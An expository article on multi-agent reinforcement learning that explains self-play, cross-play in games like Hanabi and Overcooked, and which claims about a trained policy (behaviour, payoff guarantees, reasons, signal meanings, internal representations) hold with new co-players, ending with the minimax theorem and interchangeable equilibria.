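# When game structure makes a policy's explanation independent of its co-players

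## Games, policies and training with other agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error among other agents, such as opponents in poker or partners in a cooperative card game. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to a probability for each action. People who study a trained policy usually want to explain it as well as score it: what it does, what payoff it guarantees, why it acts as it does, and what its signals mean. Whether such an explanation holds with any other players, or only with those the policy trained with, depends a good deal on the structure of the game.

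Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The players see one another's cards but not their own, and they try to build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. On a turn, a player may use a token to give a hint, which points out all of another player's cards of one colour or one rank. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) counts at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards that the players need. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content.

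Suppose an agent playing Hanabi hints "red", the hint picks out a single card in its partner's hand, and the partner immediately plays that card. The hint gave only the card's colour, and the card could have been a red 4 that was not yet playable. The partner played it because its policy treats such a hint as a recommendation. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, wrote this rule into a Hanabi program. Under the rule, the next player takes a hint about a single card to mean that the card is playable now, unless that player has information that rules it out. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives an example of another rule for the same signal, "hinting red means play the second card", which applies whether or not the second card is red. If the hinting agent is paired with a partner that follows this other rule, it still hints "red" in the same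 situations, but the partner may play the wrong card. This raises the question of whether "red means play this card" is a fact about the agent or about the pair.

### Payoffs and kinds of game

A *game*, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and for each player a function that assigns a number, the *payoff*, to every combination of strategies. "Strategy" is the usual word for a policy when the game is small. Write $s_i$ for the strategy of player $i$ and $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else. Player $i$'s payoff is then

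$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

Co-players' strategies matter when an agent acts among others, though not when it is alone in a maze. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) conclude that nobody can find or assess a good strategy for one player without considering the strategies of the rest.

When two players have only a few actions each, a table can hold the whole game. One player chooses the row, the other chooses the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff before the column player's. In matching pennies both players show a coin. The row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ:

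| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. This is called a *two-player zero-sum game*. Some authors use constant-sum games instead, where the two payoffs add up to a fixed number. Subtracting a constant from the payoffs turns a constant-sum game into a zero-sum game without changing either player's choices.

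MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use a coordination game with two actions, a and b, which pays both players 1 if they choose alike and 0 otherwise:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the two numbers in each cell are always the same, so this is a *common-payoff*, or fully cooperative, game. Hanabi is also one, since the whole team receives one score.

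The prisoner's dilemma gives each player a choice between cooperating and defecting:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1, but they disagree about whether 5, 0 is better than 0, 5. This makes it a *general-sum game*. Strictly, the term covers any game, with no restriction on how the payoffs relate, but here, as elsewhere, it mostly refers to games in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same game using years in jail. Each prisoner gets two years if both lie and seven if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor gets one year and the liar gets eight. Each player ranks the four outcomes in the same order as in the version above.

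Games differ in how the players' interests relate and in how many players there are. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022), a survey of work at the AI company DeepMind, treats these separately. Incentives range from competitive through mixed to cooperative, and the number of players ranges from two to infinity. All three tables above have two players. Adding a third player changes more than the size of the table, even in a zero-sum game.

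### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

A player who always shows heads follows a *pure strategy*. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each pure strategy and leaves the choice to chance. Once players mix, the payoff of interest is the *expected payoff*, the average over all combinations of pure strategies, each weighted by how likely it is:

$$u_i(s) = \sum_{\rho} \Big( \prod_{j} s_j(\rho_j) \Big)\, u_i(\rho),$$

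where $\rho$ runs over the combinations of pure strategies and $s_j(\rho_j)$ is the probability with which player $j$ picks its part of the combination. The product assumes that the players randomise independently of one another.

In the coordination game, let the row player choose a with probability $p$ and the column player choose a with probability $q$. The players match on a with probability $pq$ and on b with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$, so each expects

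$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

A row player with $p = 0.9$ has an expected payoff of 0.82 when the column player has $q = 0.9$ and 0.18 when $q = 0.1$, even though its own strategy is the same.

A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do:

$$BR_i(s_{-i}) = \arg\max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

In the coordination game, the best response is a if the other player chooses a more than half the time, and b if the other player chooses a less than half the time. At one half, every strategy does equally well. In some games, a single strategy is best whatever the other players do, and game theorists say it dominates the rest.

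A *Nash equilibrium*, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. No player can gain by changing only its own strategy:

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } s_i.$$

The coordination game has three equilibria: both players choose a, both choose b, or both toss a fair coin, which earns them one half on average. Equilibrium is defined for the whole set of strategies, and the definition considers only changes by one player while the others keep their strategies. It guarantees nothing about what a player earns if the others change too, although in two-player zero-sum games the minimax theorem guarantees a minimum expected payoff whatever the opponent does.

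Games such as poker and Hanabi last many turns and hide cards from the players. A policy $\pi(a \mid \tau)$ for such a game gives the probability of action $a$ after the history $\tau$ of what the agent has observed and done. Two deals that differ only in cards the agent cannot see produce the same history, and therefore the same action probabilities, unless the other players act differently. This is why hints matter so much in Hanabi. The definitions above carry over to these larger games because, as MacQueen and Wright note, any policy can be converted into a mixed strategy by a theorem of Kuhn's.

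### Learning by self-play

The payoff tables of Go and Hanabi are too large to write out, so researchers let a program learn its policy from experience, which requires other players. The common solution is *self-play*, which Zhang and colleagues define as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play needs no human players and, given a simulator, produces as much data as the computers can handle. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, chess and poker.

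The procedure is a loop. The policy, typically a neural network, starts out close to random and plays a batch of games, often filling every seat itself. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions followed by higher rewards become more probable. The adjusted policy plays the next batch, and so on for millions or billions of turns. In a common-payoff game with two players the whole process has one objective. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write it as

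$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2),$$

where $J$ is the expected score and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the policies in the two seats. Both policies come out of the same optimisation. No other partner appears in the formula.

A learner's co-players are part of its environment, and the simplest methods treat them like any other part of it. Lanctot and colleagues point out that if the co-players stay fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and solving it means computing a best response to them. In self-play the co-players are learning too, but in both cases every reward that shapes the policy is a sample of $u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ for some $s_{-i}$ that was present during training. The algorithm gets no samples for co-players that were absent. The training partners therefore belong among the conditions under which the policy was learned, along with the rules of the game and the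 reward.

In the coordination game, suppose that each player repeatedly nudges its probability of choosing a in whichever direction raises the expected payoff. The payoff $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ changes with $p$ at the rate $2q - 1$ and with $q$ at the rate $2p - 1$. If both players start at 0.51, both rates are positive and both probabilities climb to 1. If both start at 0.49, both rates are negative and both probabilities fall to 0. An initial difference of two percentage points decides whether the pair ends up playing a or b. In a real system, that difference comes from the *seed* of the random number generator. Both pairs collect the full payoff of 1, so neither pair's training score indicates that the other outcome was possible.

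Bard and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in Hanabi, where agents trained in separate runs of one actor-critic algorithm reached similar final scores but used hints very differently. One agent gave colour hints to signal that its partner could probably discard their fourth card, while another used the various colours to indicate which card its partner could play. With a different algorithm, Rainbow, the same researchers got nearly identical policies from run to run, which mostly used rank hints to mark the newest card as playable. They suspect that Rainbow's very short memory and heavy early exploration limited the range of policies it could learn, though they did not test this.

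Researchers can also deliberately vary the co-players a policy trains with. Lanctot and colleagues keep a growing list of policies for each player and draw training partners from it with chosen probabilities. Putting all the probability on the co-player currently learning gives independent learning. Putting it all on the policy from the previous round gives iterated best response, and spreading it evenly over all earlier policies gives fictitious play. The game is the same in each case, but the learner is responding to a different $s_{-i}$.

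### Cross-play

Testing a policy with its own training partners cannot reveal how much it depends on them. *Cross-play* can. A researcher runs the same training several times, changing perhaps only the seed, and then seats agents from different runs together. The scores form a square grid with one row and one column per run. Pairs that trained together lie on the diagonal and pairs that trained apart lie off it. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough* (2026) defines the self-play score as the mean of the diagonal, the cross-play score as the mean of everything else, and uses the gap between them to judge whether separately trained policies are compatible. (In this usage "self-play" names a line-up at test time as well as a way of training.)

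Lanctot and colleagues built such grids for three simple games in which two agents with a limited field of view move around a gridworld. They measured the loss as the gap divided by the self-play score, where each score is the sum of both players' rewards. In laser tag, an agent scores by hitting the other with a light beam. In gathering, the agents collect apples, and in pathfind, both score when both have reached their destinations.

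| Game | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The agents in each row had trained on the same game with the same algorithm. In laser tag, they lost a third or more of their reward when their co-players came from a training run with a different seed. The loss was greater on larger maps, where the agents saw a smaller share of the map at a time. They lost almost nothing in the other two games, even in Pathfind, where players share their reward. The researchers write that this is presumably because those games do not require the agents to coordinate.

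In Hanabi, agents can score far lower with partners they did not train with. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one self-play method, using four network designs and three seeds for each, and ran every pairing for 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with the others. Bard and colleagues had already seen a sharp drop among their own two-player agents, which scored 20 or more in self-play. Some of them scored close to zero with every other partner. The scoring contributed to those low figures, because Bard and colleagues gave zero points to a team that lost all three of its lives, however many cards it had already played. They report that this choice has a considerable effect in mixed teams, where players can misread each other.

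A cross-play score also depends on how different the runs were. Hu and colleagues cite another self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and as much as 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. That agent was not one of the twelve, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network design, but it is a reason not to treat one cross-play figure as a fixed property of self-play in Hanabi. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough* addresses this problem and proposes pairing agents from different implementations of an algorithm as well as from different seeds. Partners that the algorithm did not produce at all, such as people, differ even more. A low cross-play score is good evidence that a policy relied on its training partners, but a high one only shows that the policy works with partners like those in the pool.

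The word has a somewhat different meaning for language models, because copies of one model can play as a team without having learned the game together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that in Hanabi, teams of Grok 3 Mini copies averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini copies averaged 11.3. Teams with one copy of Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored between those two figures, without the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it comes from only one pair of models, both from 2025.

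Scores show that a pairing fails but not where, so Hu and colleagues tabulated how often each of their agents responded to a given hint with a given action. In one badly matched pair of self-play agents, the first agent hinted a particular colour to get its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but the partner responded to that hint by playing its second card.

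## What an explanation of a policy claims, and when a claim transfers

In that mismatched pair, the hinting agent still hinted the same colour in the same situations, but its new partner did not respond to the hint as its training partner had. An explanation of when the agent gives each hint therefore still held, while an explanation of how its partner responds did not. Explanations of a policy can make different kinds of claims, which depend on co-players in different ways.

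### Five kinds of claim

Take the agent from the opening example, which hints red to a partner holding one playable red card. Someone explaining this agent might make any of the following claims (the 0.9 and the 15 are only for illustration):

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | After this history, the agent hints red with probability 0.9. |
| Guarantee | The agent secures at least 15 points with any partner from a stated set. |
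| Reason | The agent hints red because the hint gets the red card played. |
| Meaning | The hint "red" means "play this card". |
| Internal | This activation in the agent's network encodes whether the red card is playable. |

This is a working distinction, not an established classification, and everyday explanations often combine several of the claims. For example, "It hints red to tell its partner to play the card" combines behaviour, reason and meaning. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) instead groups problems by whether they concern a single agent, several agents or the training process. But the answer to a question about a single agent can still depend on its partner.

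### When a claim transfers

Suppose a claim is true of a policy $s_i$ when it plays with its training co-players $s_{-i}$. Let $S'_{-i}$ be a set of strategies, or combinations of strategies, that new co-players might use. The claim *transfers* to $S'_{-i}$ if, in the same game, it is true of $s_i$ alongside every $s'_{-i}$ in $S'_{-i}$.

A claim fails to transfer to a set of co-players if any one of them makes it false, so a claim that transfers to a small set may not transfer to a larger one. Saying whether a claim transfers therefore requires naming the set. MacQueen and Wright mention two natural choices: every strategy the other players could use, or only the strategies they could learn through self-play. In the coordination game, suppose a policy learned to play *a* with a partner that also plays *a*. The claim that it earns 1 transfers to the set of partners that always play *a*, but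 not to the set of all partners that self-play can produce, because some of those play *b*.

Swapping a frozen policy's co-player and retraining with a different co-player can give opposite answers about whether a claim still holds. A frozen policy that always plays a still does so with a partner that always plays b, but it no longer earns 1. The claim "it plays a" therefore holds after the swap, and "it earns 1" does not. If the same learner instead trains from scratch with that partner, it learns to play b and earns 1, which reverses both results. Retraining produces a new policy, so it tests a claim about the learning algorithm and the game, whereas transfer, as defined above, concerns only the frozen policy. Real systems may keep learning after deployment, but MacQueen and Wright point out that a guarantee for a frozen strategy also covers the initial performance of one that continues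 to learn.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, made both kinds of change in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. Partners differed in how fast they were at each of two subtasks. The researchers trained one agent with many partners and another with a single partner, and both agents could choose which subtask their partner worked on. A third agent trained with many partners but could not choose their subtasks. The researchers then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, to recover the partner's speed from each agent's memory. The probes did best on the agent that had trained with many partners and could direct them, and worst on the agent that could not direct its partners. These results are evidence about which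 training conditions lead an agent to keep track of its partner.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers replaced a trained agent's partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent moved the new partner to the other subtask, and soup production recovered in all three kitchens they tested. The policy was frozen in this experiment, so the result is about that policy.

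### The same policy, different histories

A frozen policy gives the same action probabilities after a given history, whoever the co-players are. The co-players affect which histories occur. With two players, the probability of a complete course of play $h$ is

$$\Pr(h) = c(h)\, \prod_t \pi_1(a_{1,t} \mid \tau_{1,t})\, \prod_t \pi_2(a_{2,t} \mid \tau_{2,t}),$$

where $c(h)$ is the contribution of chance events such as the deal, and $\tau_{j,t}$ is what player $j$ has observed and done by turn $t$. Replacing player 2 changes only the last product. But that can be enough to make a history common that was rare before, or to rule it out altogether.

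The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) uses a version with 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Some players in the experiments remember only the previous round. Five numbers completely describe such a player: its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

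Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, has this form. It cooperates in all 100 rounds against a copy of itself, but only once against a player that always defects. Its five probabilities are the same in both matches. The claim "it defects after the other player defects" therefore transfers to every co-player, but whether "it usually cooperates" is true depends on the co-player.

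Behaviour claims transfer automatically only if they specify the whole history. The claim "It hints red when its partner holds a playable red card" covers many histories, and the policy may hint red after some of them and not others. How often the claim holds therefore depends on which of those histories are common with a given partner.

Histories that never came up in training also pose a practical problem. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) defines a strategy for all histories, including those with probability zero. A neural network likewise produces some output for any input. But no reward shaped its output for histories that training did not reach, and someone who only watched the agent with its training partners has not seen what it does there. Claims about the histories that training did reach remain true with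 a new partner, but those histories may no longer arise.

### Vulnerability

For claims about payoff, MacQueen and Wright define a measure of how badly transfer can fail. The *vulnerability* of a combination of strategies $s$ for player $i$, relative to a set $S'_{-i}$ of new co-player strategies, is

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(s, S'_{-i}) = u_i(s) - \min_{s'_{-i} \in S'_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s'_{-i}).$$

The first term is the payoff with the training co-players, and the second is the payoff with the worst co-players in the set. Subtracting a policy's vulnerability from its training payoff therefore gives the payoff it secures against that set, which is the $x$ in "it secures at least $x$".

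In the coordination game, a pair that has learned to play a earns 1. The worst new partner plays b, which reduces the payoff to 0, so the vulnerability relative to all partners is 1 − 0 = 1. Relative to partners that always play a, it is 0. Tit-for-tat earns 100 with a copy of itself and −1 with a player that always defects. No opponent can make it earn less, because to defect against a cooperating tit-for-tat a second time, the opponent must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, and tit-for-tat earns 2 in that round. Its vulnerability relative to all opponents is therefore 100 − (−1) = 101.

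Low vulnerability does not imply a good payoff. In the coordination game, two players that each toss a fair coin have a vulnerability of 0, but only because a coin-tosser earns one half with any partner. MacQueen and Wright prove upper bounds on vulnerability for certain games with more than two players.

Vulnerability does not measure reasons or meanings either. Suppose an agent hints red, and the red card is the second card in its partner's hand. A partner that takes the hint to mean "play the red card" and a partner that takes it to mean "play the second card" will play the same card, so the team's payoff is the same.

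### Reasons, meanings and activations

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition that makes some claims about an agent's reasons testable. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose that hinting blue were also guaranteed to get the red card played. If hinting blue would then be just as good as hinting red, the agent hints red in order to get the card played.

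Applying this definition requires a causal model of how the partner responds. Ward and colleagues allow the model to represent the world either as the agent believes it to be or as it is. In one of their examples, a spy tries to lead submarines into a minefield by signalling to them. If the signal never arrives and a submarine heads for the mines by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened anyway.

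The two readings disagree when the Hanabi agent gets a partner with a different convention. Until the partner responds to a first hint, the agent may have seen nothing that distinguishes the new partner from the old one, so its expectations, if a network can have any, are unchanged. On the first reading, the agent still hints red to get the card played but is mistaken about what will happen. On the second, the explanation is false because the hint does not get the card played. Ward and colleagues show that their subjective and behavioural definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it would still act optimally if causal relationships in its environment changed. A policy that keeps hinting red to a partner who misreads the hint does not meet that condition.

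A claim about what a message means involves the receiver as well as the sender. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiving agent does. They trained agents on small matrix games with an added message channel. In some cases, the messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent, which a study of the sender alone would have missed.

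To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues vary the message and calculate how the receiver's action probabilities change. The calculation uses the receiver's policy, so a researcher has to repeat it for each new receiver. Positive signalling can also change with the receiver, even when the sender is frozen, because it is an average over the histories the pair reaches.

A frozen network's activations, like its action probabilities, depend only on the history and any random numbers it draws. But saying that an activation *encodes* something claims a correlation across many situations, which may not hold with new co-players. In the Overcooked experiments, probes at the start of an episode recovered the partner's speed no better than a baseline that used random data, but they improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested the probes on held-out runs,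 but had trained them on other runs with the same partners. The result is therefore good evidence that the agent's memory distinguishes those partners, but it does not establish that the same probe would work for partners with other speeds.

### Policies that adapt

Some policies work out during play what kind of co-player they face and adjust to it. A policy can do this without itself changing. Weis and colleagues trained an agent on the repeated prisoner's dilemma against randomly drawn players that remember one round. The agent received no label identifying its opponent, so all its information about the opponent came from the history of play. When the researchers tested it against particular fixed strategies, it found the best response within the episode, with no change to its weights.

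A claim such as "it defects" will not transfer among these opponents, because the best response differs from one to another. The claim "it infers the opponent's rule and moves to a best response" is much more likely to transfer. It summarises many claims about how the agent behaves after long histories, for example that it defects after many rounds in which the opponent cooperated whatever the agent did.

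Weis and colleagues then froze the agent and trained a newcomer against it alone. The newcomer learned to extort the agent by exploiting its tendency to adapt, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. The claim that the agent adapts to its opponent still held, but any claim that adapting protects its payoff did not. In a version with a standard actor-critic algorithm, the newcomer earned about 1.25. If that is an average per round, the frozen agent earned at most 0.5 under the game's payoffs, half the payoff for mutual cooperation. The researchers suspect that this newcomer found a complex adversarial strategy instead of a regular form of extortion. If so, even the description of how the agent adapts may not have held.

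Adaptation can also fail without an adversary. The agent that coped with a new partner halfway through an Overcooked episode had trained on episodes where such switches were common. But *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a variant of an Overcooked agent that was so biased towards its original partner that it did not update when the partner changed.

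*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that had adapted well in single-agent tasks. The agents played a harder version of Overcooked, in which they saw only part of the kitchen and worked with kinds of teammates absent from training. They showed almost no improvement over repeated episodes and often scored below random baselines. These results show that success at adapting to new tasks is weak evidence of an ability to adapt to new partners. Low scores with unfamiliar teammates cannot show on their own whether an ability to adapt failed to transfer or the agents never acquired it.

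No policy can adapt successfully to every partner. Loftin and Oliehoek give a simple example, in which an agent chooses a row, its partner chooses a column, and each cell is the agent's payoff:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **a2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays b1 as long as the agent plays a1, but switches to b3 forever if the agent ever plays a2. Another plays b2 as long as the agent plays a2, but switches to b3 forever if the agent ever plays a1. An agent that knew which partner it had could earn 2 every round. But the history is empty at the first move, so the policy must choose a1 with the same probability $p$ whichever partner it has. Its long-run average payoff is at most $1 + p$ with the first partner and $2 - p$ with the second, so it cannot average 2 with both.

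These partners never forgive a mistake, but Loftin and Oliehoek prove that the problem remains with more forgiving ones. They consider partners with whom committing to a fixed action always leads to the same long-run average payoff, whatever happened earlier. In a coordination game with three or more actions, every learning algorithm has some such partner with which it earns less than the best fixed action would. The partner keeps increasing how long the agent must repeat an action before the partner's behavior settles, so the agent never learns that action's long-run payoff. A claim that a policy adapts successfully must therefore state which co-players it covers, just as a claim about the policy's payoff must.

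## Two-player zero-sum games: a payoff floor against every opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, a claim about a policy's payoff can hold against every opponent, including those that adapt or know the full policy. John von Neumann proved the theorem behind such claims in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). The theorem sets a minimum for what a good policy earns on average, but it doesn't determine how the policy plays or how much more it earns, so other explanations of the policy can still depend on the opponent.

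### The minimax theorem

The row player plays strategy $x$, the column player plays strategy $y$, and the row player's expected payoff is $u(x, y)$. The column player's expected payoff is $-u(x, y)$, so the row player wants $u$ to be large and the column player wants it to be small.

Suppose the row player must announce its strategy before the column player chooses. The column player will then make $u$ as small as possible, so the row player can get at most $\max_x \min_y u(x, y)$. If the column player must announce first, the row player gets $\min_y \max_x u(x, y)$. Announcing first is never an advantage, so the row player does at least as well when the column player announces first.

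In matching pennies with only pure strategies, the row player gets −1 if it announces first and 1 if the column player does. With mixed strategies it gets 0 in both cases, because whoever announces first can commit to tossing a fair coin. Von Neumann proved that mixed strategies close the gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies:

$$\max_x \min_y u(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u(x, y) = v.$$

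This is the *minimax theorem*, and $v$ is the *value* of the game. Let $x^*$ be a strategy that achieves the maximum on the left, known as a *minimax strategy*. Its worst-case payoff is $v$, so

$$u(x^*, y) \ge \min_{y'} u(x^*, y') = v \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The column player likewise has a strategy $y^*$ that holds the row player to at most $v$, whatever the row player does.

*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes how von Neumann reached the guarantee by supposing, against the rules of the game, that the opponent knew the player's choice. The floor therefore holds even if the player publishes the complete policy, including every probability, as long as the opponent cannot predict the random draws.

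The theorem also covers games with many turns, chance events and hidden cards. Kjeldsen explains that von Neumann treated a strategy as a complete plan for every situation a player might face, which reduces a long game to one choice by each player. If the same game is repeated, a row player that uses $x^*$ afresh in every round earns at least $v$ per round on average, even against an opponent that learns from earlier rounds, because the opponent's choice in each round is still some $y$.

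Any equilibrium strategy has this guarantee. Suppose $(x, y)$ is an equilibrium. Since $y$ is a best response to $x$, no column strategy gives the row player less than $u(x, y)$ against $x$, so $x$ secures that amount. Since $x$ is a best response to $y$, no row strategy earns more than $u(x, y)$ against $y$, so no row strategy can secure more. The equilibrium payoff is therefore $v$, and $x$ is a minimax strategy with vulnerability 0 relative to all opponents.

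This is why, as MacQueen and Wright point out, self-play that reaches equilibrium in such a game produces a strategy that does not rely on its training opponent. Trained agents usually only approximate an equilibrium, which makes their floor lower than $v$. With a third player, the guarantee can fail even when the payoffs sum to zero.

### Why equilibria are interchangeable

A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, and agents from separate training runs may have learned different ones. Suppose one run produced the equilibrium $(x, y)$ and another produced $(x', y')$. If the row player from one run meets the column player from the other, their payoffs satisfy

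$$u(x, y') \ge u(x, y) \ge u(x', y) \ge u(x', y') \ge u(x, y').$$

Each step holds because one of the strategies is a best response. For the column player, a best response minimizes $u$.

- $u(x, y') \ge u(x, y)$, because $y$ is a best response to $x$.
- $u(x, y) \ge u(x', y)$, because $x$ is a best response to $y$.
- $u(x', y) \ge u(x', y')$, because $y'$ is a best response to $x'$.
- $u(x', y') \ge u(x, y')$, because $x'$ is a best response to $y'$.

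The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs in it are equal. The pair $(x, y')$ is therefore also an equilibrium. The row player can't gain by deviating, because $x$ earns $u(x', y')$ against $y'$ and no row strategy earns more. The column player can't gain either, because $y'$ holds $x$ to $u(x, y)$ and no column strategy holds it lower. The same argument works for $(x', y)$. Agents that have reached equilibrium therefore earn the same in cross-play as they did with their training opponents.

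The proof fails in the coordination game, where both players get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Let $(x, y)$ be the equilibrium where both play a, and $(x', y')$ the one where both play b. The chain would begin with $u(a, b) \ge u(a, a)$, which is false because $u(a, b) = 0$ and $u(a, a) = 1$. Playing a is still a best response to a for the column player, but the column player now wants $u$ to be large, so the inequality is reversed. The step from $u(x', y)$ to $u(x', y')$ fails for the same reason. The two steps that use the row player's best responses still hold.

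In *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1951) made interchangeability a general condition by calling a game *solvable* if replacing any player's strategy in one equilibrium with that player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games are always solvable. One of his unsolvable examples is a coordination game in which both players get 1 if they match and −10 if they do not. Each player can secure an average of −4.5 by tossing a fair coin, but two players who follow different pure equilibria each get −10. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) makes the general point that combining strategies from different equilibria can leave players with less than they could have secured alone.

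In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable and also secure the equilibrium payoff. Interchangeability alone does not provide this floor. In another of Nash's examples, each player's choice gives the other player either 1 or 0 and does not affect the chooser's own payoff. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium and the game is solvable. Yet a player can get anything from 0 to 1, depending on the other player's strategy.

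### One floor, several strategies

The following game shows how much the guarantee does not determine. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, and the column player's payoff is the negative of that number.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| **D** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the row player chooses U with probability $p$, it earns $3p - 1$ on average against c1, $1 - 2p$ against c2 and $3p$ against c3. Raising $p$ increases the payoff against c1 but lowers the payoff against c2. At $p = 0.4$, both are 0.2 and the payoff against c3 is 1.2. Any other $p$ would bring the payoff against c1 or c2 below 0.2, so 0.2 is the most the row player can guarantee. The column player can hold it to 0.2 by choosing c1 with probability 0.4 and c2 with probability 0.6, since U and D then both earn 0.2. The value of the game is therefore 0.2.

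The minimax mixture is safe, but it is not the best reply to an opponent who always plays c1. Against that opponent it earns 0.2, while U would earn 2. Switching permanently to U would lose the mixture's payoff floor, because U earns −1 against c2.

Now give the row player a third action, M, which has a payoff of 0.2 against every column. The value is still 0.2, because M also yields 0.2 against the column player's mixture. Always playing M is now a minimax strategy too.

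| Row player's strategy | c1 | c2 | c3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U with probability 0.4, D with 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Always M | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always U | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that always plays M behaves differently from one that mixes U and D, and it earns a sixth as much against c3. Randomising between those two strategies in any proportion also secures 0.2. The game's structure therefore fixes the payoff floor but not the agent's behaviour. The extreme case is a game that Miltersen and Sørensen call parsimonious penny matching in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*. Bob either hides a penny or pretends to, and Alice wins the penny if he hid one and she guesses which side is up. The value of the game is 0 and Alice can never lose, so all her strategies are minimax strategies, including always guessing heads.

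The minimax strategies in the three-row game earn different payoffs only against c3. This follows from a theorem that Miltersen and Sørensen credit to Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley and to Gale and Sherman. Some minimax strategy earns more than the value against a given pure strategy of the opponent exactly when no equilibrium strategy of the opponent uses that pure strategy. The column player never plays c3 in equilibrium, so some minimax strategy earns more than the value against it. The column player does play c1 in equilibrium, so every minimax strategy earns exactly 0.2 against an opponent who always plays c1, even though always playing c1 is a mistake.

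To profit from that mistake, the row player has to accept a lower floor. Without M, for example, choosing U with probability 0.5 raises its payoff against c1 to 0.5 but lowers its payoff against c2 to 0. In matching pennies, every mistake an opponent can make is of this kind, because the equilibrium uses both actions, and a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between them averages 0 against every opponent.

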